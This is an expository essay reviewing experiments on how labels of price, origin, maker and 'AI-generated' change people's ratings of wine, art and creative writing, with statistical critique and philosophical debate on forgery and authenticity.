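Costanigro and Jablonski (2021), in *Consumer Stigma and the Reputation Trap Hypothesis*, tested such a label in two liquor stores in Colorado, a state that produces wine but is not famous for it. They recruited 322 shoppers and gave each four wines from bottles in brown bags, two from Colorado and two from California. Everyone learned each wine's grape variety, and shoppers who came in the second half of the day also learned its state of origin.

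The shoppers rated each wine from 1 to 5 and said whether they would buy it at each of six prices. A random draw then selected one wine and one price, and anyone who had said yes to that price had to buy the bottle, with $8 or $12 from the researchers to put towards it. This gave shoppers a reason to answer honestly, because exaggerating could force them to buy a wine for more than they thought it was worth, and understating their interest could make them miss a good deal. Their answers are therefore more reliable than the stated prices in Goldstein's pilot.

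Among the 236 shoppers who drank wine at least once a week, learning that a wine came from Colorado lowered its rating by an average of 0.11 points, which is weak evidence of any effect (one-sided p = 0.10). When Costanigro and Jablonski analysed the four Colorado wines separately, only one had a significantly lower rating. The information had a clearer effect on what shoppers were willing to pay. They offered about $1.10 less for the Colorado wines, a large drop from average offers of $6 to $8 without the information. The shoppers who would otherwise have offered the most reduced their offers the most, and they are the most likely to buy wines that usually sell for $15 to $20.

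Learning that a wine came from California, the leading wine state, reduced offers by about $1.05, 5 cents less than learning that it came from Colorado. Costanigro and Jablonski interpret these results as evidence of a stigma against Colorado wine, but if Colorado's reputation were the problem, the reduction should have been much smaller for California.

They suggest that "California" without a more specific place such as Napa Valley made shoppers think of cheap bulk wine. They also mention that Coloradans may be biased against Californian wine. A simpler explanation is that the shoppers who came later in the day would have offered less for any wine. Later shoppers did have somewhat lower incomes, although adjusting for income and gender hardly changed the results. Randomly choosing which shoppers received the information, regardless of when they came, would have ruled this out.

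Origin had a stronger effect in *Pride and prejudice in the evaluation of wine?*, where participants tasted identical wines presented as coming from either Texas or France. They preferred the "French" wine and were willing to pay more for it. People who identified strongly with Texas rated the wines much as everyone else did. But the comparison can't separate any harm from the Texas label from any benefit of the French one, and comparisons between AI and human labels have a similar problem.

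The Colorado study is a closer test of a disclosure rule because it compares each wine with and without a true label. Taste ratings changed little and offers changed more, which may mean that drinkers enjoyed a Colorado wine about as much when it was labelled but thought a shop should charge less for it.

### Where the comparison with AI labels fails

The most important difference is what the label tells people. A price or a region is a clue to quality, even if an unreliable one. Rangel argues that it makes sense for the brain to use such clues because its own measurements are noisy. His argument can be written as a weighted average:

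judged quality = w × sensed quality + (1 − w) × expected quality

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is higher when people can trust their senses more. In an invented example, a wine tastes like a 5 out of 10 and w is 0.8. If a $90 price leads the drinker to expect an 8, the judged quality is 5.6. If a $10 price leads them to expect a 4, the judged quality is 4.8. The difference in price changes the rating of the same wine by 0.8 points.

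On this account, relying on price is reasonable if expensive wine is usually better. Masset and Raub cite research that found this pattern in German wines. But in Goldstein and colleagues' blind tastings, price barely predicted how much untrained drinkers enjoyed a wine. Those drinkers might have done better to ignore price, but few people have tasted enough wine blind to find that out.

An AI label tells viewers how something was made, but not directly how good it is. Its effect on expected quality depends on what each viewer thinks of AI, which can change as the systems improve. Viewers may expect a clumsy picture or an impressive one, depending on the AI pictures they have seen before. People usually agree that a $90 price suggests a better wine than a $10 price, but they don't agree on what an AI label implies about quality.

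People may also care how a work was made, even if they think its quality is the same either way. A reader might want a poem to express something its author felt, or object to AI because of its effect on artists' jobs. A lower rating for such reasons isn't a mistake about quality, and better AI work wouldn't necessarily remove it. The weighted average leaves out this preference, so wine prices can't measure how strong it is.

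Some wine labels describe a production method. In *Naturally biased?* (2026), Braut, Paissoni and colleagues served the same Italian red wine, a Barbera, to 253 people, most of them students. One group learned only the grape and the year. A second group also learned that it was a natural wine, and a third learned all of this and received an explanation of how natural wine is made. The label was true, as the researchers had made the wine from organic grapes without adding yeast or sulphites.

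The word "natural" changed what people reported about the wine. They rated its appearance 7.30 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.76 without the word, and its aroma 6.18, compared with 5.48. The share who noticed vinegar fell from 31% to 18%, and the share who called the wine sour from 67% to 52%. But the difference in overall quality, 6.49 compared with 6.20, was not statistically significant, and people were not willing to pay more. Braut and colleagues compared two dozen descriptions across three groups, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When they adjusted for age and gender, only the improvement in appearance remained significant, and only among people without wine training.

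This experiment suggests that telling people how something was made can change particular impressions of it without much effect on their overall judgement. It is an imperfect guide to AI labels, because many people like the word "natural". People in the natural group also thought the wine was more sustainable, which nobody is likely to infer from the word "AI". A closer comparison with AI labels would tell people something true but unattractive about production, such as that a factory had adjusted the wine's flavour with additives.

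The EU exempts edited text from AI labelling, so a label on a news article is a clue to its quality, much like a low price. A label on an AI-generated film scene isn't, because deepfakes must be disclosed even after careful editing.

Wine shoppers also expect a price and usually a place of origin on every bottle, so tasting from a brown bag is unusual. Most pictures and articles have no notice about how they were made, so an AI label may stand out more than a price tag, at least until people get used to it.

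Finally, wine gives people unusually little to examine. The visitors in Basel had 10 millilitres in each glass, and Plassmann and colleagues' participants drank through a tube. People can keep looking at a picture or reread a paragraph, which should make them rely more on the work itself. A label might therefore matter less for a painting than for a sip of wine. But Masset and Raub cite an experiment by Roberta Veale and Pascale Quester in which cues such as price still strongly influenced people who could taste the wine, so direct experience doesn't guarantee that people will ignore a label.

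## What does the name of the maker do to the judgement of art?

Information about a painting's source changes how people rate it, even though they can look at it for much longer than they can taste a sip of wine. In *Modulation of aesthetic value by semantic context* (2009), Ulrich Kirk and colleagues randomly labelled images of artworks as coming from a gallery or as computer-generated. People rated the images with the gallery label significantly higher.

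*Contextual bias and insulation against bias during aesthetic rating* (Kirk and Freedberg, 2015) describes an experiment in which 14 people with no formal training in art lay in a brain scanner and rated reproductions of paintings from the Louisiana Museum of Modern Art, near Copenhagen. Half the images were labelled with the museum's name, and the other half were labelled as generated on a computer by the experimenter. All the images showed museum paintings, and the researchers had checked that no participant knew them, so the gap in ratings came from the labels.

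The ratings rose and fell with activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the region that responded to price in Plassmann and colleagues' wine experiment. In both experiments, this activity is only indirect evidence of pleasure.

The two labels look like an early version of "made by a human" and "made with AI", but they also differ in prestige and money, which Kirk and Freedberg suggest as reasons for the result. A museum has chosen the gallery picture, probably from many others, and somebody may have paid a lot for it. Neither is true of a picture that a scientist made for an experiment. Because every picture had one of the two labels, nobody can tell whether the museum's name raised the ratings or the computer label lowered them.

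### Does the label change what people notice?

A label may change how people look at a painting. Someone who reads a museum's name may remember other paintings, search this one for a style or a meaning, and so notice things that another viewer misses. Their ratings then differ because they have noticed different things in the same picture.

Some of the brain scans fit this account. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the gallery label increased activity in the entorhinal cortex and temporal pole, regardless of how much people liked the picture. Kirk and Freedberg think these regions were helping people recall what they knew about art and culture. In *Is it the picture or is it the frame?*, Silveira, Fehse and colleagues (2015) showed people paintings from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and attributed some of them to an adult education centre instead of a computer. Both labels implied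 a human painter, so they differed mainly in prestige. The museum's name increased activity in parts of the parietal cortex, again regardless of how much people liked the work. Parietal regions help to direct attention but also do other things, so the scans can't prove that people looked more carefully.

Another team scanned people's brains while they viewed portraits by Rembrandt. *Revealing Rembrandt* (Parker, 2014), a commentary by one of the researchers, links the appreciation of authenticity to coordinated activity between brain regions that process images and regions involved in decisions. This doesn't show that people enjoy a supposed fake less, since a viewer who suspects a forgery may examine it more closely and enjoy doing so. Parker also writes that the findings probably reveal nothing specific to Rembrandt.

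Labels can also make a picture easier to understand. Kirk and Freedberg cite work by Russell in which people rated abstract and semi-abstract art more highly the second time, after learning the title and the artist's name. One possible reason is processing fluency. *Artistic-Value Descriptions Are Associated with Higher Aesthetic Ratings than Social-Value Descriptions* describes this as the idea that people may like a work more when an interpretation makes its features easier to organise. A title such as "Harbour at Night" can do that for a canvas of dark smears. A bare "AI" notice gives viewers no such help, and if it directs their attention anywhere, it is probably towards faults such as distorted hands.

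### Effort as a clue to quality

The maker's name can also serve as evidence of quality. A viewer who cannot tell whether an abstract painting is good may ask how much work went into it, assuming that more work usually produces a better result.

In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues told people different things about how long a work had taken to make. According to the encyclopedia article *Effort heuristic*, they said that a poem had taken either 4 or 18 hours in their first experiment, and that paintings had taken either 4 or 26 hours in another. People thought better of the same work when they believed it had taken longer. The researchers called this shortcut the effort heuristic.

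People's beliefs about art affect whether they take long hours of work as a sign of quality. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, ran two experiments in which they prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. They stated the theory outright in one experiment, and in the other they only changed whether participants judged the work's quality or the artist's talent first. Participants inferred high quality from long hours only when they had the effort theory in mind.

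This makes it hard to predict how much an AI label will lower ratings by making people think a work took little effort. Most people know that a generator can produce a picture in seconds, so those who think good art takes hard work should rate the picture lower. But if changing the order of two questions can weaken the inference from effort to quality, the drop in ratings may vary a good deal with the setting in which people see the label.

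### Originals, copies and the artist's hand

People prefer an original to a perfect copy, and neither attention nor evidence easily explains why. The two look the same, so a viewer couldn't find anything worse about the copy by looking harder. George Newman and Paul Bloom investigated this preference in five experiments with imagined cases of duplication, reported in *Art and authenticity* (2012).

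*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two experiments. In the first, 180 people estimated the value of two real paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and the others read that one artist had copied the other's painting. All of them learned that only one of each painting existed, so rarity could not explain a difference.

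People who believed the resemblance was a coincidence gave the two paintings similar values. Those who believed one was a copy valued it especially low and the original especially high. Newman and Bloom argue that people value a painting partly as a performance, and someone who copies a composition hasn't done the work of inventing it. People may have valued the original more because they took the copying as a sign that it was worth copying.

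In the last experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. Some read that the maker had worked mostly by hand, and others that the maker had used machinery for much of the work. People valued the sculpture much more when it was made mostly by hand, but this made far less difference to how they valued the furniture. The difference for the sculpture was even larger when the artist had made only one. Newman and Bloom see this as evidence for contagion, the belief that something of the artist passes into an object through touch, much as fans treasure a guitar that a rock star has played.

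Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes an experiment in which participants explained why an exact duplicate of a painting called *Dawn* was not *Dawn*. One wrote, "It wasn't touched by Frederick's hands, seen by his eyes," and another answered that the copy "has no soul".

Touch may not be the cause, though. A sculptor who works by hand also controls every detail, and probably spends more time and skill on the work. *The Mind in the Object* reports studies that varied whether an object was handmade or machine-made and whether its symbolic content came from a person or from software. It argues that people value objects made or conceived by people as expressions of a human mind, and that neither touch nor scarcity nor creative performance can explain the results. The effect appeared only for objects with a symbolic meaning, not for useful or merely attractive ones. If this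 explanation is right, an AI label should lower people's judgement of a poem or a portrait more than their judgement of a wallpaper pattern.

Newman and Bloom asked about value rather than enjoyment, and it is well known that copies sell for less. Prices can depend almost entirely on a name. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* recounts how a street vendor in New York offered unlabelled originals by the graffiti artist Banksy. He took four hours to make his first sale, two canvases at $30 each. Each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market. The stall and the low price were also cues, so this was not a neutral blind test. But it shows that a picture's market price can be thousands of times what a passer-by will pay for its looks.

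### How the explanations could combine

All three explanations may be true at once. Judged quality can be the weighted average from Rangel's argument about wine, in which w is the weight on what people sense rather than expect. For art, a second equation can add the maker's achievement:

judged value = (1 − a) × judged quality + a × achievement

Here a is between 0 and 1, and is higher for people who care more about what the maker accomplished. Suppose that a picture looks like a 6 out of 10. The viewer expects a 7 from a painter and a 4 from a computer, and rates the achievement at 8 for the painter and 2 for the computer. If w is 0.8 and a is 0.25, these are the results, along with those for a long look that lets the viewer rely entirely on the picture itself (w = 1):

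| Invented example | "Painter" label | "Computer" label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief look (w = 0.8) | 6.65 | 4.70 | 1.95 |
| Long look (w = 1) | 6.50 | 5.00 | 1.50 |

Looking longer removes the 0.45 points that came from expectations about quality. The other 1.50 points remain, because looking doesn't change who made the picture. A change in attention would instead alter the 6.

Experiments that collect a single rating under each label, as Kirk and colleagues' did, can't separate these parts. Researchers could partly separate them by varying how long people look, or by asking about the picture and its maker separately. The distinction matters because people who care about the maker's achievement may not be making a mistake, unlike people who guess wrongly about quality.

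### Is a changed rating a mistake?

Philosophers have long debated this question through cases of forgery. Their favourite is *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which a Rotterdam museum unveiled in 1937 as a Vermeer and a leading authority called the master's finest work. It was painted by the Dutch artist Han van Meegeren. Dutton's essay *Artistic Crimes* describes how van Meegeren went on to paint more than a dozen fake old masters, one of which reached Hermann Göring. He confessed only when the Dutch authorities tried him after the war for selling a national treasure to the enemy. His confession didn't change how the painting looked, which raises the question of why anyone should think less of it.

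Alfred Lessing and Arthur Koestler thought that learning a work was misattributed should not change anyone's judgement of its aesthetic merit. A false attribution matters to a buyer, a historian or a court, but in their view aesthetic merit lies in what people can see or hear, which a new attribution doesn't change. Koestler concluded that someone who pays a fortune for a Picasso drawing, but wouldn't want a reproduction they could not tell from it, is at best confused and at worst a snob. On this view, the people in the scanner who marked down pictures labelled "computer" were biased.

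There is good evidence that irrelevant information can change how people rate art. Kirk and Freedberg describe experiments by Harvey and colleagues in which 151 people in total learned that one of two companies was sponsoring their participation with $30, $100 or $300. They then viewed 60 paintings, each next to the logo of the sponsor or of the other company, and afterwards preferred those shown with the sponsor's logo. A sponsor's logo has nothing to do with how good a painting is, so this effect is an error whatever theory of art one holds. It also shows that people's ratings can't be trusted to reveal what is relevant, though it doesn't follow that the maker is as irrelevant as the sponsor.

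In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman argued that authenticity matters, while still holding that art is for looking at. He imagined a viewer who has an original and a forgery side by side, knows which is which, and can see no difference. *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (Allesøe, 2018) quotes his three reasons why this knowledge makes an aesthetic difference to the viewer now. The knowledge is evidence that there may be a difference the viewer can learn to see, it makes looking now part of the training for seeing that difference, and it changes how the viewer should examine the two pictures today.

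Once experts had accepted one of van Meegeren's fake Vermeers, they used it to judge the next one, and their idea of a Vermeer drifted towards van Meegeren's work. After he confessed, they could tell his pictures from Vermeer's, and today an informed amateur can too. Dutton finds some of the later fakes so poor that he wonders how anybody could have believed in them. Learning the true maker's name corrected a mistake that a false name had caused, though a defender of blind judgement could also use the story, since Vermeer's name had made experts admire weak pictures.

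Goodman's argument gives people a reason to look differently, but not to rate the forgery lower, and he explicitly declined to rank such works. Allesøe also objects that sorting pictures by author is a job for an archivist, and that Goodman never explains why the difference should count as aesthetic. The argument doesn't fit experiments with random labels either. Kirk and colleagues' participants could not have learned to tell the "computer" pictures from the others by looking, because nothing but the label set them apart. The argument fits truthful labels on AI-made pictures better, since they can teach people what such pictures look like.

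Dutton gives a more direct reason to change the rating. He imagines a listener called Smith, who is thrilled by a pianist's speed and accuracy on a Liszt recording. A friend then tells him the pianist played at practice tempo and an engineer sped up the tape. Smith's enthusiasm disappears. Dutton thinks it should, because Smith was admiring the pianist's feat as well as the sounds, and nobody had played the piece that fast.

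For Dutton, every work of art is a performance in this sense, even a painting that has hung in a museum for centuries. We can enjoy the shape of a piece of driftwood, but we can't call it witty or well made. We also can't see some achievements unless we know the conditions under which the artist worked. Fifteenth-century Italian painters had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, and each found his own way to make the colours agree. Someone who sees only a pleasant combination has missed part of what the painter did. A forgery is therefore wrong because it misrepresents an achievement. A pianist also misrepresents his achievement if he announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he has carefully prepared, even though every note is his own.

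Lessing's side has a good answer to the Liszt example. Smith should lower his opinion of the pianist, they can say, but not of the recording, which is as exciting to listen to as it was a minute ago. Dutton concedes that people can separate the sounds from their origin. But he denies that informed listeners ever do so completely, or that they should, because an interest in what someone achieved is part of treating something as art.

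Dutton's argument is more convincing for the question "How good a work of art is this?" than for "How much do you like looking at it?" Someone who changes their answer to the first question after learning who made the work is responding to a relevant fact. A changed answer to the second may reflect a real change in pleasure, but the person may also have let their opinion of the maker influence what they said about the picture. Kirk and colleagues asked for aesthetic ratings, which people could interpret as either question. Horton and colleagues found that an AI label affected price and skill more than the ratings as a whole, which is roughly what one would expect if people partly keep the questions separate.

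Even on Dutton's view, many label effects would be mistakes. He thinks declaring a painting worthless because it is a forgery is as crude as ignoring its origin. He also accepts that some wrong names hardly matter. If Shelley turned out to have written a few decent stanzas credited to Keats, readers would not have to revise their opinion of the achievement much. A famous name can therefore raise ratings by more than any difference in achievement would justify.

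Newman and Bloom's experiments don't settle the matter in Dutton's favour either. They show that ordinary people value paintings much as he recommends, but most people could be wrong about this. Their evidence for contagion might even make the preference for originals look like superstition, but *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that contagion effects aren't clearly irrational, even if they began as magical thinking. An owner who believes the artist's soul has soaked into the canvas is mistaken, but may also care about a real historical connection with the painter.

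### When is a disclosure penalty unfair?

Whether it is unfair to rate a work lower because AI made it depends on what the rating is for. Suppose a publisher wants the most attractive cover for a cookbook. If the jury marks down the best design after learning that AI made it, the jury makes the mistake Lessing and Koestler describe. The publisher can prevent this by hiding the source of each design until the jury has voted, and can still disclose the source to readers later.

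A prize for artistic achievement is different. Dutton reports the philosopher Kendall Walton's comment that creating the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, because it would be too easy. A viewer may think the same about a dazzling picture made in ten seconds from a one-sentence prompt, so hiding the AI label from that viewer would be closer to cheating than showing it.

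The penalty is harder to defend when people use the label to predict flaws. Suppose AI-made illustrations are clumsier on average than human ones. A viewer can then reasonably expect less of one before seeing it. But once the viewer has looked at it and found no flaw, marking it down for clumsiness means judging it by the group average when the illustration itself is better evidence.

A true label can also give a false impression of the work behind a picture. One artist may type a prompt and publish the first result, while another spends forty hours choosing, combining and repainting. If both pictures are just labelled "AI", viewers will probably underestimate the second artist. By Dutton's standard, that artist has a legitimate complaint, because the label hides an achievement. The EU's separate icons for generated and modified content help only a little, since neither shows how much skill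 the human part required.

What counts as an achievement can also change. Dutton thought listeners might one day accept electronic acceleration and praise the engineers for it, and he did not object as long as listeners knew what they were hearing. If people come to recognise skill in directing an image generator, the part of the penalty based on achievement should shrink, but the part based on wanting a human behind the work may not.

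Another argument for honest attribution doesn't depend on ratings. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, argues that undetected forgeries distort people's understanding of art by creating false links between styles, qualities and periods. Someone who had learned about Vermeer from van Meegeren's fakes would have looked for heavy-lidded, sunken eyes in Vermeer's portraits, though he never painted them.

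## How much does an "AI-generated" label lower ratings of the same work?

People rate creative writing about 6% lower on average when they believe that AI wrote it, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), which covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. The researchers preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. Prestige can hardly explain the gap, because all but one experiment described the human author only as "a participant in a prior study", whereas in Kirk and colleagues' work the alternative to the computer was a famous museum.

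### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

Between March 2023 and June 2024 the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person read one short text, saw a label saying who had written it, and rated it. The early experiments used separate seven-point scales for creativity, quality and enjoyment. Most later ones combined answers to several questions into a single appeal score. ChatGPT had written the texts in 15 of the experiments, so the AI label was true and the human label false.

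In one experiment, 2,753 people read a short piece of narrative prose. The first-person pieces scored 5.32 for enjoyment with a human label and 4.89 with an AI label. Their quality scores were 5.58 and 5.38, respectively.

The last experiment instead presented human-written stories as AI-generated. Its 1,572 participants read stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably without help from AI. Average appeal was 4.94 under the human label and 4.58 under the AI label. The AI label can therefore lower ratings even when readers haven't noticed real traces of ChatGPT's style.

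The exact average drop, 6.2%, comes from *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article by Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. For a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7, that is a loss of about 0.3 points. The percentage depends on where the scale starts, though. If the same answers ran from 0 to 6, the story would fall from 4 to 3.7, a drop of nearly 8%. A magazine summary, *The authenticity penalty*, gives the average drop as a standardised effect size, d = 0.24, which doesn't depend on where the scale starts. It also reports that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

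An effect of this size is hard to see in individual readers. If d is −0.2 and ratings are normally distributed, a person who sees the human label will rate a text higher than another person who sees the AI label about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if labels made no difference. With a typical standard deviation of 1.4 points, the average drop is 0.28 points, which would also result if 28 in 100 readers each took off one point and the rest took off nothing.

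None of the experiments had a group that saw no author label, so the 6% difference may partly come from the human label raising ratings. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, adds that Prolific attracts people fairly comfortable with technology, and that reactions to music or visual art could differ.

### Attempts to remove the penalty

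Raj and colleagues spent most of the project looking for conditions that would shrink or eliminate the penalty. One experiment tested two of the changes in this table, so it counts in two rows.

| What the researchers varied | Experiments | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | 2 | No consistent change |
| Poem or prose; positive, negative or neutral emotion | 1 | No clear change |
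| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | 2 | Contradictory results |
| Judging the text as art or for objective quality | 1 | No clear change |
| Reading about AI's abilities beforehand | 1 | No clear change |
| Giving the AI a name and human traits | 5 | Larger in one, no clear change in four |
| Presenting AI as a tool that a person used | 4 | Readers marked down joint work too |

Some early results did not hold up in later experiments. In the first experiment with different characters, the label lowered enjoyment of stories about humans from 5.11 to 4.73 but made no difference to stories about aliens, which scored 4.55 and 4.56. This suggested that people objected to AI writing about human life. In a similar experiment with 3,510 people, the label lowered ratings of stories about aliens too, and stories about animals had a larger penalty for creativity and quality. Giving the AI a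 human personality increased the penalty in one experiment but had no clear effect in three more.

The researchers also asked whether the AI label leaves people with mixed feelings. They had participants rate a text's good qualities (P) and its bad qualities (N) separately, and combined the answers:

ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

In two experiments, the AI label lowered the text's appeal but didn't change ambivalence scores, which are highest when a reader sees a lot of both good and bad in the text.

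"No clear change" is limited evidence that the penalty stayed the same. In an experiment with about 900 people in four groups, even completely removing a penalty of 0.24 would produce a statistically significant result less than half the time. The comparison between artistic and objective judgement is more convincing because it had 3,590 participants, as is the finding about human traits because it comes from several experiments. Smaller reductions could still have gone undetected in all of them.

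### Two studies that found no penalty

An earlier draft by the same team, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reached a different conclusion about stories. In it, 1,383 Americans read one of ChatGPT's stories about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa. The stories were either factual or fictional, and were attributed to either ChatGPT or "an author". The AI label did not significantly change ratings of creativity, quality or enjoyment, and fiction fared no worse than fact.

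The sample was large enough that the study would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the later average, a d of 0.24. The reported test statistics imply differences of at most about 0.06 standard deviations in either direction, with a 95% confidence interval extending no further than about 0.17. The penalty for these stories was therefore either absent or smaller than the later average.

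The draft did report a small penalty for poems, and Raj and colleagues suggested that readers react badly when AI writes about distinctly human experience. They withdrew the draft in June 2024 because its findings no longer reflected their newer data. Their published average leaves out a pilot experiment that included non-fiction, evidently this one, though they report that including it gives a similar result. Timing may explain the difference, since ChatGPT had been public for less than four months at the time. The subjects may matter too, because someone who wants to know what happened to Amelia Earhart may not care much who wrote the account.

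Todasco and Cesare also found no reliable penalty among 254 readers of very short fiction. The average scores were 4.72 with a human name, 4.52 with the AI system's name and 4.37 with no author line. The gap between the human and AI names was d = −0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to +0.17. That range includes both zero and the average penalty in the 16 experiments. With about 80 people in each group, the study had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a penalty as large as that average. It would have needed about 270 in each group for an 80% chance. The result does make a penalty of half a standard deviation unlikely for these stories.

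Work labelled as AI-generated scored slightly higher than work with no author line (d = +0.10, interval about −0.19 to +0.40). Even the low end of that interval is a smaller penalty than 0.24. The comparison is imperfect, but it is a good reason not to treat 6% as a forecast of the effect of a legal notice.

The small average difference may also hide differences between readers. Readers who felt positive about AI were about as willing to recommend a story under either label, while readers with a low opinion of AI preferred the human label. How much an AI label lowers ratings may therefore depend on the audience's opinion of AI.

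### Pictures

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis that calculates the average effect of an AI label across earlier experiments. De Rooij searched for research published between January 2017 and September 2024. He included experiments that compared art labelled as AI-made with either art labelled as human-made or unlabelled art, and grouped the measurements by type of response.

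The drop was moderate for meaning, which includes creativity, profundity and the skill behind a work (26 studies, 49 effect sizes). It was small for emotion and value, such as liking, awe and beauty (27 studies, 94 effect sizes). Learning that AI made a picture seems to lower people's opinion of the achievement more than their pleasure in looking at it, as Horton and colleagues' results also suggested.

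De Rooij also found a small drop in ratings of perception, which covers basic features such as colour and brightness. Only six studies contributed to this result. People who disapprove of AI art may give it lower marks on every question, including one about colour, so the drop doesn't show that the label changes what they see.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* that the penalty varied with the art and the audience. The label lowered ratings of meaning less for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract art, but it lowered ratings of emotion more. Older participants reacted more negatively than younger ones. Online experiments gave stronger evidence of bias than those in laboratories and galleries, where the effect sometimes nearly disappeared.

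The last two patterns may be hard to separate because laboratories often recruit students, while online samples usually include more older adults. An apparent effect of age could partly come from the setting, or the reverse. People in a gallery also have more to look at and fewer reasons to think about the label than people who see a picture on a survey page.

One laboratory study of young people fits neither pattern. In *Will people embrace AI art?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 60 Chinese students with an average age of 21 rated 80 AI-generated paintings. Half the paintings were labelled "Created by AI" and half carried the name of an invented human painter. Those with human names were rated higher on all four scales, with reported d values of 0.63 for creativity, 0.73 for liking, 0.81 for delicacy and 0.92 for aesthetic value. Each painting kept the same label throughout, but differences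 between the paintings probably don't explain the result, because another group had rated the two sets about equally without labels.

Those d values are too large to compare with the others, however. They match a formula for two separate groups, although every student rated paintings under both labels. Dividing the reported t statistics by the square root of 60, as in the within-person calculation for Horton and colleagues, gives 0.44 to 0.65. Converting these figures to the between-person scale requires the correlation r between a student's average ratings under the two labels:

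d(between) = d(within) × √(2 × (1 − r))

If r were 0.8, the range would be about 0.28 to 0.41, still above the average for creative writing but no longer several times as large. Seeing both labels 40 times may also have encouraged the students to compare them.

De Rooij's main objection to this research is that many experimenters present AI as an independent artist. He argues that artists usually use AI as a material or a tool, and that the idea of a machine artist may make people think of AI replacing humans. He therefore doubts that the results clearly correspond to real situations. The criticism is fair for labels such as "Created by AI", but a more realistic description may not raise ratings much. Raj and colleagues' readers also gave lower ratings to stories described as written by a person using AI.

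### AI labels outside the arts

A much wider meta-analysis of how consumers respond to AI labels combines 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. The average d is −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14). This is close to the figure for creative writing, possibly by coincidence, since most of the studies have nothing to do with creative work. The largest category is operations and management, with 38% of the effect sizes, and others concern finance, healthcare and law. Entertainment and lifestyle accounts for 18%, with an average d of −0.18.

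The average also says little about any single case. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average, while a prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. The prediction interval is much wider because it includes the real differences between studies:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier for 95% coverage. With τ² = 0.25, SE = 0.038 and t = 1.97, the interval is −0.21 ± 0.99, or from −1.20 to 0.78. An AI label could therefore lower ratings severely in some settings and raise them considerably in others. If the true effects are normally distributed, about a third of them are above zero.

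The average effect of an AI label is −0.31 on feelings and −0.11 on beliefs and judgements, so AI labels seem to put people off more than they lower their opinion of how well AI performs. The average is −0.38 in within-person studies, where each participant sees both labels, and −0.19 in between-person studies, where each sees only one. This supports the suspicion that seeing both labels sharpens the contrast. The effect is −0.53 when the AI supposedly performs worse than a human and −0.11 when it supposedly performs better.

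The penalty also depends on whom AI is compared with. It is −0.27 against a human expert, but there is none against a non-expert (0.01). This makes Raj and colleagues' result more surprising, because their readers preferred the writing of an unknown survey participant. People may want stories to come from a person even if they accept that AI gives better financial advice than an amateur.

### Why do people mark AI work down?

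Raj and colleagues' preferred explanation is that AI writing seems less authentic. They measured perceived authenticity in eight experiments and used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a label into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't:

total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here a is the change in perceived authenticity that the AI label causes, and b is how much higher a person rates the text for each extra point of authenticity, among people who saw the same label. *The authenticity penalty* reports a total effect of −0.327 points, of which −0.292 came through authenticity. The direct effect was −0.034, which was not statistically significant. On this calculation, authenticity accounts for about nine tenths of the penalty.

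But the calculation doesn't prove that a loss of authenticity causes the lower rating. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so they can say that the AI label lowers both authenticity and ratings, but they didn't control how authentic readers found the story. Readers may call a story inauthentic because they already dislike it for some other reason. A general bad impression could also lower both answers.

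Other variables passed the same test. In the experiment with 2,753 readers, the penalty also disappeared after adjustment for how human the writing seemed, the emotional response to it or its meaningfulness. In later experiments, how much readers liked the author often passed the test too. If almost any favourable opinion of a text can "explain" the penalty, the method is not very good at identifying the real cause. Raj and colleagues have a reasonable argument for authenticity, since it passed in every experiment that included it and still predicted ratings after they adjusted for the other variables. That makes it the most consistent candidate, but an experiment would have to change authenticity alone to show that it is the cause.

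Readers' estimates of effort show how mediation analysis can mislead. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers guessed that a story had taken 148 minutes to write under the human name, 75 minutes with no author line and 6 minutes under the AI name. Those who guessed longer times enjoyed the stories more, as the effort heuristic predicts. For one story, mediation analysis estimates that the AI label reduced enjoyment by 0.99 points by lowering estimates of effort, and raised it by 1.11 points directly. Yet readers enjoyed that story about equally under both names. It seems more likely that people who enjoyed the story assumed that the author had spent longer on it than that the label had two large and opposite effects.

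A better test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the penalty changes. Zhang and colleagues tried this by varying how much effort a picture seemed to take. They told 60 students about SuperPainter, an invented AI system that took 30 to 40 minutes to finish a picture, then showed them a mix of pictures labelled as the work of SuperPainter, ordinary AI or human artists. They report that higher perceived effort went with better ratings. But the students also read that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan on the system, so they had reason to expect better pictures regardless of how long each one took.

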